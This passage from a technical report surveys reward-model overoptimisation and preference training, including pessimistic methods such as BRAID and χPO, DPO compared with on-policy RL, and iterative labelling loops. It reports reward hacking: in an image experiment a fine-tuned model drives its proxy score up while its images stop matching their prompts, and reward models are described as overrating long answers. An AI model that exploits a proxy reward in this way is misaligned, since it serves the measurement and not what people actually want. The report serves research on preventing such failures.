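The biological tests use about 700,000 measured enhancers, which are 200-letter stretches of DNA that regulate a gene's activity, and about 300,000 untranslated regions of RNA, each 50 letters long. The reward for an RNA sequence is the average number of ribosomes it carries. Uehara and colleagues trained a network on one part of each dataset to serve as the true reward. From the other part, they kept only enhancers below the 95th percentile of activity and RNA sequences below the 60th, so the archive lacked the best designs.

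Both versions of BRAID produced sequences with higher true rewards than fine-tuning on r̂ with the same KL penalty. Fine-tuning on r̂ in turn beat two methods that train or steer a diffusion model to imitate the top 5% of labelled sequences. The paper shows these results in bar charts without exact values. The KL penalty was very weak (α = 0.001), so the comparison mainly tests the uncertainty bound.

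For images, the archive contained 255,490 photographs scored by the LAION aesthetic predictor. The true reward was the LAION score if a vision-language model found the requested object in the picture, and zero otherwise. Uehara and colleagues list the scores for four checkpoints from a run that did not use the uncertainty bound.

| Model | Mean true reward | Images without the requested object |
|---|---|---|
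| Base model | 5.789 | 0 of 400 |
| Checkpoint 1 | 6.228 | 0 of 400 |
| Checkpoint 2 | 6.870 | 0 of 400 |
| Checkpoint 3 | 6.484 | 50 of 400 |
| Checkpoint 4 | 0.200 | 389 of 400 |

At checkpoint 3, the 350 images that still showed the right object had an average aesthetic score of 7.4, so the aesthetic score was still rising while the true reward fell. The collapse came entirely from images that did not match the prompt, which the LAION predictor scores highly. The reward model had learned to imitate that predictor, so this failure reflects a requirement missing from the labels more than errors in unfamiliar regions. BRAID's images scored higher than those of the unpenalised run and matched their prompts.

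None of these comparisons is strictly offline. In the DNA and RNA experiments, each method could use 2,400 evaluations of the true reward to decide when to stop and, for the Gaussian-process version, how wide to make the bound. For images, Uehara and colleagues used the true reward to pick each method's best checkpoint. BRAID therefore beat unpenalised runs that had been stopped at a good point. A developer with no further labels might easily pick checkpoint 4.

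### Pessimism for language models

For language models, the uncertainty estimate usually comes from an ensemble of reward models. In practice, developers average the members' predictions, take the lowest one, or subtract a multiple of their variance from the average. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who can shift probability towards the low predictions but pays a KL cost for doing so. The resulting reward is

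r_pess = −α log(average of exp(−rᵢ/α)),

where rᵢ is the prediction of member i. As α grows, this approaches the average, and as α shrinks, it approaches the lowest prediction. If the predictions follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance s², it equals μ − s²/(2α), so the KL coefficient also sets the size of the variance penalty. (The adversary's coefficient could differ from the policy's. Hahami and colleagues make them equal for simplicity.)

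Suppose five reward models score an answer at 1.3, 1.2, 1.2, 1.1 and 0.2, for an average of 1.0. At α = 0.25, the exact formula gives 0.58 and the variance rule gives 0.59. At α = 0.1, the exact formula gives 0.36, but the variance rule gives −0.03, which is below all five scores. Hahami and colleagues nonetheless recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, because the distribution's shape beyond its mean and variance is hard to estimate from a few predictions. They calculate that with five models, even the estimated variance is typically off by about 70%.

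Huang and colleagues avoid estimating uncertainty for individual answers. Since C_cov controls how far the reward model's accuracy carries over to the policy, they penalise it directly by adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. The solution then satisfies

r̂(x) = α[p(x)/base(x) + log(p(x)/base(x))] + constant.

With the KL penalty alone, the probability ratio grows exponentially with r̂/α, because only the logarithm appears in the brackets. The added term makes this growth roughly linear. In the toy example, using both terms with α = 0.1 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.10, 0.58 and 0.32. The mean reward is then 0.61 if C is worth 1 and 0.36 if C is worth 0.2. Using the KL penalty alone with α = 0.3 gives about the same mean reward if C is worth 1 (0.60), but only 0.28 if C is worth 0.2.

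Their algorithm, χPO, applies this formula within direct preference optimisation, so it needs no separate reward model. It replaces the logarithm of the probability ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm, and clips extreme values. Huang and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons needed to come within ε of a competing policy grows in proportion to that policy's C_cov divided by ε². For methods without pessimism, the number depends on the worst coverage among all the policies that training might reach.

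Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference between the KL-penalised policy and χPO's with an example that has n comparisons and four possible outputs. Half of the time, the base model produces a safe output with reward 0.5. It produces each of two rare outputs with probability 1/(2n), one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. The fourth output accounts for the rest and has reward 0. For n = 10, there is a 12% chance that neither rare output appears in any comparison, and the reward model may then confuse them. If it does, at α = 0.2 the KL-penalised policy gives the zero-reward rare output a probability of 53%, while χPO's solution gives it 15%. A larger α would protect the KL-penalised policy by keeping it closer to the base model, but the policy would then learn little. Huang and colleagues prove that no value of α makes its shortfall shrink as fast as χPO's.

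χPO treats an output as uncertain because the base model rarely produces it. That makes sense when labellers compared the base model's own outputs, as the theory assumes. It would be no help with BRAID's kind of archive, in which a common output may have no labels. The best α for χPO also depends on the coverage of the unknown best policy, and Huang and colleagues have no data-driven way of choosing it. A default value works for every competitor at once but gives a weaker guarantee.

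### Whether the uncertainty bounds hold

BRAID's theorems assume that ĝ(x) is valid for every output the base model can produce. Statisticians can prove this for linear models and Gaussian processes when the true reward fits the model, but no such proof is available for large neural networks. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) argues that pessimistic methods with strong guarantees are rarely applicable because their uncertainty estimates come from linear theory, which offers little guidance for modern language models.

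A common workaround is to treat the last layer of the reward model as a fixed set of features and apply the linear theory to these features. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one such method, which checks whether a new response resembles the training responses in this layer. But the network learned the features from the same limited labels. If it gives an unusual response nearly the same features as a familiar one, the bound on its reward will be narrow no matter how wrong the prediction is.

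Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which the uncertainty estimated by ensembles of language reward models was only weakly related to their actual error. Hahami and colleagues add that ordinary training on choices makes calibration worse, because a preference held with 51% confidence gets the same label as one held with 99%. They recommend keeping the labellers' confidence where it is available. They also suspect that the freely tuned variance penalty in earlier work partly made up for poor calibration.

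Tuning can correct bounds that are too narrow by the same factor everywhere, but not bounds that are too narrow only where labels are missing. If C's bound in the toy case were 0.2 instead of 0.8, the pessimistic policy would produce C 40% of the time, and its mean reward would be 0.28 if C's true reward is 0.2, no better than without pessimism. Widening all the bounds fourfold would restore the protection against C but also penalise B, whose bound was already right.

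A developer can check for this problem by withholding the best-scoring labels, much as Uehara and colleagues did when they built their archives. The developer fits the reward model and the bounds to the remaining labels, then checks how often the withheld rewards fall within the bounds. This tests extrapolation towards better outputs, which fine-tuning requires, whereas a random held-out sample tests only outputs similar to those used for fitting.

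Errors that all the members of an ensemble share are harder to find. Averaging J reward models whose errors have variance s² and correlation ρ leaves an error variance of

s²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

With ρ = 0.5, five members reduce the variance to 60% of its original value, and a hundred reduce it only to 50.5%. Reward models trained on the same labels from similar base models often make the same mistakes. Afrin and Shihab cite a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that ensembles help more when their members differ before reward-model training begins, but that every member still shares some failures.

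Disagreement among an ensemble's reward models doesn't reveal an error they all share. If every model overrates long answers by the same amount, the scores are the same as if long answers really were better. Afrin and Shihab prove that, without further assumptions, nobody can tell these two cases apart using only the ensemble's scores. Measuring the shared error requires an outside measure of quality. A single noisy judge isn't enough, because its own noise looks like an error common to the whole ensemble. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures with independent errors, such as an exact verifier and a separate judge, can remove the distortion this noise causes.

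## Offline preference training and the value of fresh samples

A developer with a fixed dataset of preferences can fit a reward model and run RL against it, or train the policy directly on the preferences. Both approaches use the same labels, but RL also needs a steady supply of on-policy samples, which take a lot of compute to generate. No person labels these samples, so it isn't obvious why they should help.

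### From the closed-form solution to DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best-known way of training directly on choices. It starts from the KL-penalised solution, q(x) = base(x) exp(r(x)/α)/Z, and solves it for the reward:

r(x) = α log(q(x)/base(x)) + α log Z.

Every policy p is therefore the best policy for some reward, which up to a constant is

s(x) = α log(p(x)/base(x)).

This s is the policy's implicit reward. Constants don't affect Bradley–Terry probabilities, so the sum Z, which nobody can compute, drops out. Using s as the reward model in the usual log-likelihood gives the DPO loss for each stored pair:

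−log σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected)).

In the toy case with α = 0.25, the solution's implicit rewards are −0.42 for A, 0.08 for B and 0.58 for C. These are the true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 with 0.42 subtracted from each, so the differences between them are correct. A policy that fits the choices perfectly is already the KL-penalised optimum, so it needs no RL step.

DPO needs much less memory than PPO. PPO usually keeps four networks loaded: the policy, the base model, the reward model and the value network. DPO needs only the first two, and because the stored responses never change, the developer can compute the base model's probabilities for them once and then unload that model. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) adds that PPO is sensitive to its settings, while DPO trains more stably. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*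 (2025) points out that DPO's updates are also less noisy, but that no theorem guarantees that lowering the loss raises the expected reward.

The log-likelihood has no finite optimum when one output wins every comparison, so IPO (identity preference optimisation) replaces it with a squared error. This sets a finite target for the difference between the two log-ratios, and overshooting the target raises the loss. Diffusion-DPO adapts DPO to images, whose exact probabilities are hard to compute. It adds noise to both images in a pair and uses denoising errors in place of log-probabilities, so the policy learns to denoise the chosen image better than the base model does and the rejected image worse.

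### Outputs that the stored pairs leave out

The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of outputs in the stored pairs. Suppose that labellers compared only A and B. The loss is then lowest when B is 2.64 times as likely as A, regardless of C's probability. Probabilities of 26.1%, 68.9% and 5% for A, B and C meet this condition, but so do 2.75%, 7.25% and 90%. The KL divergence from the base model is 0.44 in the first case and 2.42 in the second. A penalty estimated from the policy's own samples would differ between the two cases, but the DPO loss is the same in both.

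In a real network, shared parameters determine what happens to C. An example from Song and colleagues shows how this can go well. Three responses start out equally likely, and the network represents the second as halfway between the first and the third. The stored choices compare only the first two, and labellers prefer the second. If training makes the second response 7.4 times as likely as the first, the shared parameters also make the third 7.4 times as likely as the second. The probabilities are then 1.6%, 11.7% and 86.7%, so the preferred response has fallen from 33% and most of the probability has moved to a response that nobody labelled. The network has extrapolated correctly if the third response is the best of the three, but it has promoted a bad response if the third is bad, and the loss is the same in both cases.

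### The same labels, with and without fresh samples

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran the controlled comparison that much of the later debate refers to. They used four public preference datasets, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and side-by-side chatbot comparisons from Chat Arena. A preference model with 11 billion parameters relabelled every pair in the datasets, in place of human raters.

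In the offline runs, Tang and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter policy on these pairs with the IPO loss. In the runs they call online, they first trained a second preference model, the same size as the policy, on the same pairs. The policy then generated two responses to each prompt, the smaller preference model chose the better one, and the policy trained on the result, again with the IPO loss. In this report's terms, these runs had on-policy samples but no online feedback. Tang and colleagues tried many settings for the offline runs and only one for the on-policy runs. They measured success by how often the 11-billion-parameter model preferred the policy's responses to those of a fixed strong policy.

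With both methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, which is the overoptimisation seen earlier. On all four datasets, the on-policy runs peaked higher, and they generally did better at the same KL divergence. The advantage was largest for summaries and helpfulness. Tang and colleagues then tested five possible explanations for the gap.

The first possible explanation was coverage, meaning a wider variety of responses. They saved every pair from an on-policy run, about 128,000, and trained a new policy on them offline. With the pairs in their original order, this reproduces the on-policy run exactly. With the pairs in random order, the result was little better than ordinary offline training, except on Chat Arena, where it came much closer to the on-policy result. Light shuffling did no harm. The policy therefore has to train on the right responses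 while it is still likely to produce them, and including them somewhere in the dataset is not enough.

The second candidate explanation was data quality. The final on-policy model, which wrote much better responses than the starting policy, generated pairs of responses, and the 11-billion-parameter model labeled them. Offline training on these pairs barely improved the starting policy. Pairing responses from a half-trained model with responses from a fully trained one did no better, despite the larger contrast in quality. Results were good only when at least one response in each pair came from the starting policy or a policy close to it. One reason may be that lowering the probability of a response the policy produces 20% of the time can free up to 20% of its probability for better responses, whereas lowering the probability of a response it almost never produces frees almost none.

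The policies trained offline classified preferences more accurately than the on-policy models, which contradicts the third explanation, that offline training produces poor classifiers. Using their implicit rewards, the offline policies picked the preferred response in 60% to 70% of the stored pairs, while the on-policy models stayed below 50%. Yet the on-policy models wrote better responses, and among the offline runs, accuracy had little relation to win rate. The offline loss rewards correct ranking, which a policy can achieve by making the preferred response unlikely and the rejected one even less likely. Tang and colleagues observed this pattern, and the probability of preferred responses fell most sharply in the offline runs.

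To test the role of the loss function, they replaced IPO with plain fine-tuning on the better response of each pair. The gap remained on most datasets but largely disappeared on Chat Arena. With this loss, shuffled on-policy data worked about as well as on-policy training, so the effect of data order seems to come partly from using a loss that compares two responses. Finally, they tried policies with up to 11 billion parameters. The gap narrowed slowly, and they couldn't tell whether it would close.

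The judge in this study was a model, and the policies were small by current standards, but later work mostly accepts the result. *Explicit Preference Optimization* concedes that training on the policy's own samples may often produce better results, but argues that offline methods still deserve study. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) says that pairs sampled from the current policy reveal ranking errors that don't show up in stored pairs. It adds that training on these samples mostly reshapes existing behavior, because the policy can learn only from responses it produces.

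### What coverage theory requires of each method

Song and colleagues prove that DPO and RL need different kinds of coverage, even with the same labels. They define global coverage as a limit on the ratio p(x)/base(x) that holds for every output x and every policy p. Since a policy could put all its probability on one output, the smallest limit that works is 1 divided by the base model's lowest output probability. In the toy case, this is 20, because output C has a probability of 0.05. For text, a 50-token response whose tokens each have a probability of one half has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, so the limit is at least 10¹⁵.

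Global coverage is sufficient for DPO. If ε is the mean squared error of the implicit reward on the base model's outputs, the policy falls short of the best policy by at most a constant times C√ε. DPO also needs some condition of this kind. Suppose the base model never produces the scrambled output D, and the DPO policy gives A, B and C each 4% less probability than the ideal solution does. Their implicit rewards are then only 0.01 too low, and the differences between them are exactly right. But the missing 4% goes to D, which makes the policy's KL divergence from the base model infinite. Song and colleagues prove that IPO can fail in the same way.

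RL with a KL penalty requires less coverage from the base model. The policy that maximises predicted reward minus α times the KL divergence must do at least as well on that objective as the base model, whose KL divergence is zero. If the predicted rewards lie between −R and R, the policy can gain at most 2R in reward, so its KL divergence can't exceed 2R/α. The base model therefore has to cover only policies within that distance, which Song and colleagues call local coverage. The shortfall has the same form as before, with C replaced by the largest ratio among those policies, which is never larger than C and may be far smaller.

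The theorem depends on a bounded reward. Developers can easily clip the output of a reward model, but DPO's implicit reward is the logarithm of a probability ratio, which is unbounded. Local coverage may also offer little protection, since a policy close to the base model in KL divergence can still give some outputs a much higher probability than the base model does.

Offline methods with pessimism, such as χPO, need a weaker condition than either of these, because the data must cover only the policy they are compared with. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2026) extends this kind of guarantee to labels flipped at random to protect privacy. If a tenth of the labels are flipped, the paper's bound on the shortfall grows by a factor of 1.25, and offsetting this takes about 1.6 times as many labels. If a quarter are flipped, it takes four times as many.

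### HyPO: fresh samples without labels or scores

If DPO's weakness is that it can't control KL divergence outside the stored pairs, fresh samples should help even if they are unscored. Song and colleagues test this with hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO). Each update computes the DPO loss on a batch of stored pairs and estimates a KL penalty from responses sampled from the current policy. Only the stored pairs have labels, and there is no reward model.

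The penalty works as a policy gradient in which each sampled response x has a reward of −log(p(x)/base(x)). The policy trained on comparisons of A and B produced C 90% of the time, and each of those samples gets a reward of −log 18 ≈ −2.9. The penalty therefore lowers C's probability even though no stored pair contains C.

Song and colleagues compared HyPO with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using two sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. GPT-4 judged the summaries.

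| Policy size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO won more often than DPO while staying closer to the base model, as the theory predicts. It still did worse than published results for PPO on the same task, so KL control seems to account for only part of the advantage of RL. On a chat model with 8 billion parameters, DPO lowered the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO kept it at 8.09. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers to instructions and corrects for length, the win rate rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO. Unlike DPO, HyPO has to generate text during training, but it needs no reward model or value network, which saves memory and training.

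### How a reward model can help without new information

A reward model trained on stored choices contains no human judgement beyond those choices. Its scores for fresh samples can't add any, because processing data never creates information about its source. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) formalises this argument by proving that the two-stage method and DPO have the same solutions if the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same reward functions and both are optimised perfectly.

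They also prove that fresh samples by themselves add nothing in one simple setting, where the method treats human-written answers as winners and the policy's own samples as losers. In the method's linear form, the samples contribute zero to the expected gradient, for the same reason that a constant baseline does, so the method reduces to ordinary fine-tuning on the human answers.

The experiments in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* nevertheless showed a clear gap. All of them used the DPO loss to train Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. The reward model started from the same supervised model as the policy, learned from the same choices and had just one extra layer. In the on-policy runs, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. The table gives the reported win rates against human-written summaries, with GPT-4o as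 the judge.

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on stored choices | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO on stored choices, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| DPO on fresh samples | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Stored choices, then fresh samples | 59.3% | 59.4% |

DPO on stored choices and DPO on fresh samples took the same number of training steps, so extra training doesn't explain the difference. The fresh pairs do have more contrast, since each pairs the best of 25 summaries with the worst. Tang and colleagues' data tests suggest that contrast alone has little effect, but the two studies differ in too many ways for those tests to rule it out as the explanation here.

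Swamy and colleagues propose that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. In their maze example, judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the goal without crossing a wall, while producing one requires choosing the right turn at every junction. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they are large enough to represent complicated ones. A reward model can therefore learn a simple rule from the stored choices, and RL then finds the policy that follows from it. DPO has to find the policy directly, among many that fit the same choices but don't correspond to any simple rule. On this account, both methods use the same information, but the two-stage method searches a smaller set of policies.

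There is some direct evidence that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. When a 6.9-billion-parameter policy wrote several summaries and a reward model chose one, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model chose about as well as one the size of the policy. For a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, larger reward models brought no clear gain.

The explanation also predicts that the gap should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this twice with the smaller model. First, they cut the summaries to two words, which left little to plan. Training on stored choices gave a win rate of 21.9%, and a further round on fresh samples raised it only to 23.2%. In the second test, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a hidden reference summary appears in the output in the same order. Judging by ROUGE-L requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows the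 reference can copy it. Fresh samples barely changed the score, which was 0.352 compared with 0.354 for DPO, while a second pass over the stored choices reached 0.358.

Both results fit the prediction, but they also fit other explanations. Two-word summaries leave far fewer possible outputs, so stored pairs cover them better, and coverage theory would also predict a smaller gap. A reward model without access to the reference summary will score fresh samples inaccurately, and inaccurate scores wouldn't help the policy, whatever causes the usual gap.

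### The rival explanations

Swamy and colleagues tried to rule out several alternative explanations. One was that redundant samples make optimisation easier, in which case more of them should help. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the fresh samples raised win rates by only about half a point. Another was that reward models benefit from varied training data in a way that policies don't, in which case a narrow dataset should shrink the gap. To test this, they replaced the human choices with GPT-4o's judgements of pairs that all came from the supervised model. DPO then reached a win rate of 56.8%, and a further round on fresh samples raised this to 65.2%, a gain similar to the earlier one.

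They also doubt that KL control explains the whole gap, since their offline and on-policy runs used the same regulariser. That argument is weaker than it looks because DPO's regulariser constrains only the outputs in the training pairs, and those outputs change when fresh pairs replace stored ones. HyPO's failure to match PPO is better evidence that something besides KL control is involved.

The remaining alternative is that explicit reward models generalise better than implicit ones, and Swamy and colleagues confirm that they do. Explicit reward models were better than DPO policies at predicting held-out choices and at picking the best of several new summaries. Tang and colleagues had found a similar difference and suggested that their preference model might have benefited from seeing both responses together. But Swamy and colleagues' reward model scored each response separately, so this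 can't be the whole reason. They see the difference as another consequence of judging being simpler, because an implicit reward model has to encode a policy as well as a judgement.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute that last step. They also find that implicit reward models generalise worse than explicit ones, especially on unfamiliar data, even when both use the same training data, loss and language model. But they present evidence against the idea that implicit models generalise worse because they must generate as well as judge. They argue that small differences in how a model computes its reward can greatly affect how well it generalises. If so, explicit reward models could still give RL its advantage, but not because judging is easier than writing.

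### When offline training is the better choice

DPO on stored choices often achieves most of the improvement with far less compute. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, it achieved 71% of the best gain over the supervised model at 1.4 billion parameters and 81% at 2.8 billion. To get the rest, they had to train a reward model, then generate and score 25 summaries per prompt. If that takes too much compute, a second pass over the stored choices takes little and could be tried first.

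The case for offline training is stronger when each sample is expensive. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains agents for multi-step research tasks and uses DPO to avoid the high cost of RL. It samples several attempts at each task from the supervised model, scores them, and pairs each of the two best with each of the two worst, which gives about 21,000 pairs. This takes one round of sampling, and both attempts in every pair come from the policy that DPO starts from, which is the property that mattered most in Tang and colleagues' data tests.

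Fresh samples also help less when the stored data already contain the best outputs. Tang and colleagues cite Tajwar and colleagues' finding that on-policy training brings no clear gain when the reward model's highest-scoring outputs lie within the range of the stored data. The benefit may also be smaller when outputs are very short or when a reward model can't learn the reward well.

The stored pairs need to resemble what the policy currently produces. DPO can train on responses from any source, but pairs from a stronger policy barely helped in Tang and colleagues' experiments. More passes over the same data won't necessarily make up for a mismatch. When Song and colleagues ran DPO for five passes, the policy drifted further from the base model than it did with HyPO. If the stored pairs are far from what the starting policy produces, the budget is better spent on drawing new pairs from that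 policy and having people label them.

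## Collecting new labels as the model changes

A developer who can still request labels usually alternates between labelling a batch of the current policy's outputs and updating the reward model or the policy. The simplest version labels ordinary samples from the policy, without adding a bonus for unfamiliar outputs (optimism) or searching for the most informative comparisons.

### What a second round of labels corrects

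Suppose the first reward model predicts rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 for A, B and C, but C's true reward is only 0.2. At α = 0.25 the policy produces C 52% of the time, so 200 new pairs drawn from it include about 72 that compare B with C. The same number of pairs from the base model would include about five. The reward model predicts that C will win 45 of the 72 comparisons, but labellers choose it in only about 31. Refitting on these choices lowers C's predicted reward towards 0.2. The policy then produces C only 4% of the time, and its mean reward rises from 0.28 to 0.36. If C's true reward had been 1, the new labels would have confirmed the prediction and the policy would have kept its mean reward of 0.69. Pessimism, which uses no new labels, lowered the mean reward by 0.31 in that case.

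*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a loop at Meta. The team developed 15 versions of the language model behind user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, adding new human comparisons to the old ones and retraining the reward model as they went. The table shows how often four successive reward models correctly predicted which of two replies to a stored conversation annotators preferred. Guessing would give 50%.

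| Trained on labels up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October 2024 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November 2024 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December 2024 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each reward model was much less accurate on batches collected after its training data, and retraining on a new batch restored accuracy without lowering it on older batches. When annotators chatted with the character live, accuracy on later batches was only 50% to 55%. Both the product and the policy changed over these months, so the table can't show how much of the drop came from the policy.

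Keeping the old labels matters too. If C really is worth 1 and α is 0.1, the policy produces C 97% of the time, and only about one pair in 800 includes A. A reward model trained on those pairs alone could badly overrate A and still fit every label, and the next policy would shift back towards A.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared ways of handling old labels over four rounds, each with new preferences on 1,000 instructions. The preferences came from a larger reward model instead of human labellers. Training on all the preferences collected so far gave much higher true reward than using only the latest round or a fixed-size sample from every round. For most methods the gains shrank after three rounds, and all of them still showed a little overoptimisation after four. The policy had only 410 million parameters, so larger models may need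 a different number of rounds.

### A few large rounds or many small ones

Suppose that 2% of a base model's proteins carry one stabilising mutation and 2%, independently, carry another. A laboratory can make 1,200 measurements, and nobody knows whether each mutation strengthens or weakens the other's effect. A single round of 1,200 would include about 24 proteins with each mutation but probably none with both. With two rounds of 600, the first contains about 12 of each, which may be enough to show that each mutation helps. If fine-tuning then puts each mutation into half of the proteins, the second round contains about 150 with both. With twelve rounds of 100, the first would contain only about two proteins with each mutation, and the first update would be based mostly on noise.

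Small rounds also slow down laboratory work, because an assay often takes about as long for 600 samples as for 100. If each round takes three weeks, two rounds of 600 take six weeks and twelve rounds of 100 take 36. People who compare texts on a screen can answer continuously, so extra rounds mainly add computing.

The computation this takes depends on how the developer updates the networks. The periodic version that Asghari and colleagues tested retrains them from scratch each round on all the labels collected so far. With K equal rounds, it processes each label (K + 1)/2 times on average. At 25,600 choices per round, collecting 200,000 labels takes about eight rounds, or an average of 4.5 passes per label. Retraining after every batch of 64 would take 3,125 rounds and more than 1,500 passes per label.

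The online version avoids this by adjusting the existing networks a little after each batch. It samples 16 responses to each of 64 prompts and collects one label per prompt, a choice between two responses picked at random. After updating the reward model, it trains the policy on those pairs and on the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest. It then repeats the policy training on 64 more prompts without labels, so there are 32 sampled responses per label from which to select training examples. In simulations, more frequent updates gave better policies from the same number of labels.

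Iterated DPO, which Xiong and colleagues studied, needs no separate reward model. Each round draws pairs from the latest policy, has them labelled and runs DPO on them. The pairs therefore come from the same policy that DPO starts from. Offline training worked best under this condition in Tang and colleagues' data tests.

The developer also has to choose the reference model for the KL penalty. If each round penalises distance from the previous round's policy, the total distance from the base model has no fixed limit. With an accurate reward, the first round multiplies the base probabilities by exp(r/α), the second multiplies the result by the same factor, and after k rounds the policy is the one-round solution for α/k. In the toy case with α = 0.25 and C worth 1, C's probability rises from 52% after the first round to 91% after the second and 99% after the third. Penalising distance from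 the base model would keep it at 52%. Asghari et al. and Nie et al. both use a moving average of earlier parameters as the reference, which slows the policy's change without keeping it close to the base model.

Online AI feedback, which Guo and colleagues proposed in 2024, makes every training step a new round of labeling. Another language model chooses between two new responses, and the policy trains directly on that choice. If the aim is to please people, though, the judge's choices are only a less expensive substitute for human labels and can be wrong in systematic ways. Leaving out the reward model can also reduce performance. When Asghari and colleagues trained online without one, the results were somewhat better than with offline training but fell well short of their version with a reward model.

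### HERO: from clicks to a graded reward

For images, one person can supply all the labels. *HERO* (Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on one prompt at a time, such as "photo of one blue rose in a vase". In each round, the model generates 64 or 128 images, and the evaluator marks the good ones and picks the best of them. Unmarked images count as bad.

Good-or-bad labels give the policy no way to distinguish a nearly perfect image from one that barely passed. HERO therefore trains a small network to turn each image's latent, Stable Diffusion's compressed version of the image, into a vector. The training loss for each pair of a good and a bad image is

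max(0, 0.5 − cos(best, good) + cos(best, bad)),

where cos is the cosine similarity between two vectors. (The paper prints the two similarities with their signs reversed, which would push good images away from the best one.) If a good image has a similarity of 0.6 to the best and a bad one has 0.3, the loss is 0.2, and it reaches zero once the gap is at least 0.5. The reward of an image is then its similarity to the best image. Images that resemble the best one closely get rewards near 1, and even the bad images differ in how low they score. DDPO then updates the policy with these rewards.

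HERO also stores the starting noise of every good image. Similar noise tends to produce similar images, so half of the next batch starts close to the noise that produced the best image, and the other half starts close to the noise that produced the good ones. As a result, the evaluator sees more promising images sooner, and the policy gets more high rewards to learn from.

The fourfold reduction in labels comes from a test with the prompt "1 hand", for which Stable Diffusion often generates deformed hands. After 1,152 labels, collected in nine rounds of 128, 34.2% of the hands generated with HERO looked normal, compared with 11.9% for the base model. D3PO, which trains on online human feedback in the style of DPO, had reached 33.3% with about 5,000 labels. The ratio is rough because Hiranaka and colleagues took that figure from D3PO's paper without rerunning the method, and judging whether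 a hand looks normal is subjective. DreamBooth, a supervised method, reached 28% after training on four images that the evaluators had picked, which suggests that a few good examples account for much of the gain.

On four other prompts, 512 labels raised success rates from 35–42% to 75–99.5%. But for mountains seen from a train window, a better prompt written by GPT-4 reached 93.8% without any fine-tuning. The same evaluators gave the training labels and judged the results. The test images also started from the preferred noise, so the success rates don't show how well the new weights work from ordinary noise.

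In the ablations, a reward of one for good images and zero for bad ones raised the success rate on one prompt from the base model's 40% to 78%, and the graded reward raised it to 91%. Reusing the noise helped on another prompt, but starting every image from the single best noise made training unstable.

Unlike an ordinary reward model, HERO's reward scores only images the evaluator has just labelled, so the policy learns from exactly as many images as there are labels. By comparison, DiffusionNFT, which uses a known reward, scores 1,152 images in a single round. Later work on language models reports larger reductions in labelling. Asghari and colleagues matched offline training on 200,000 simulated choices using fewer than 20,000, partly by choosing which responses to compare.

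### Learning from the people who use the model

Users of a deployed model react to its current outputs, which gives the developer new labels at no extra cost. Cursor, which makes a code editor, gets enough of these reactions to do without a reward model. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, so the best policy makes a suggestion only when p exceeds 0.25.

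The policy gradient uses these rewards directly and needs samples from the current policy, so Cursor has to deploy each new version before it can take another step. Deploying a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. For the same number of requests, this is about 1% more accepted suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the main benefit was fewer interruptions.

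Cursor applied the same approach to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they could release a new version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The reward came from users' responses, and part of it depended on the agent's edits.

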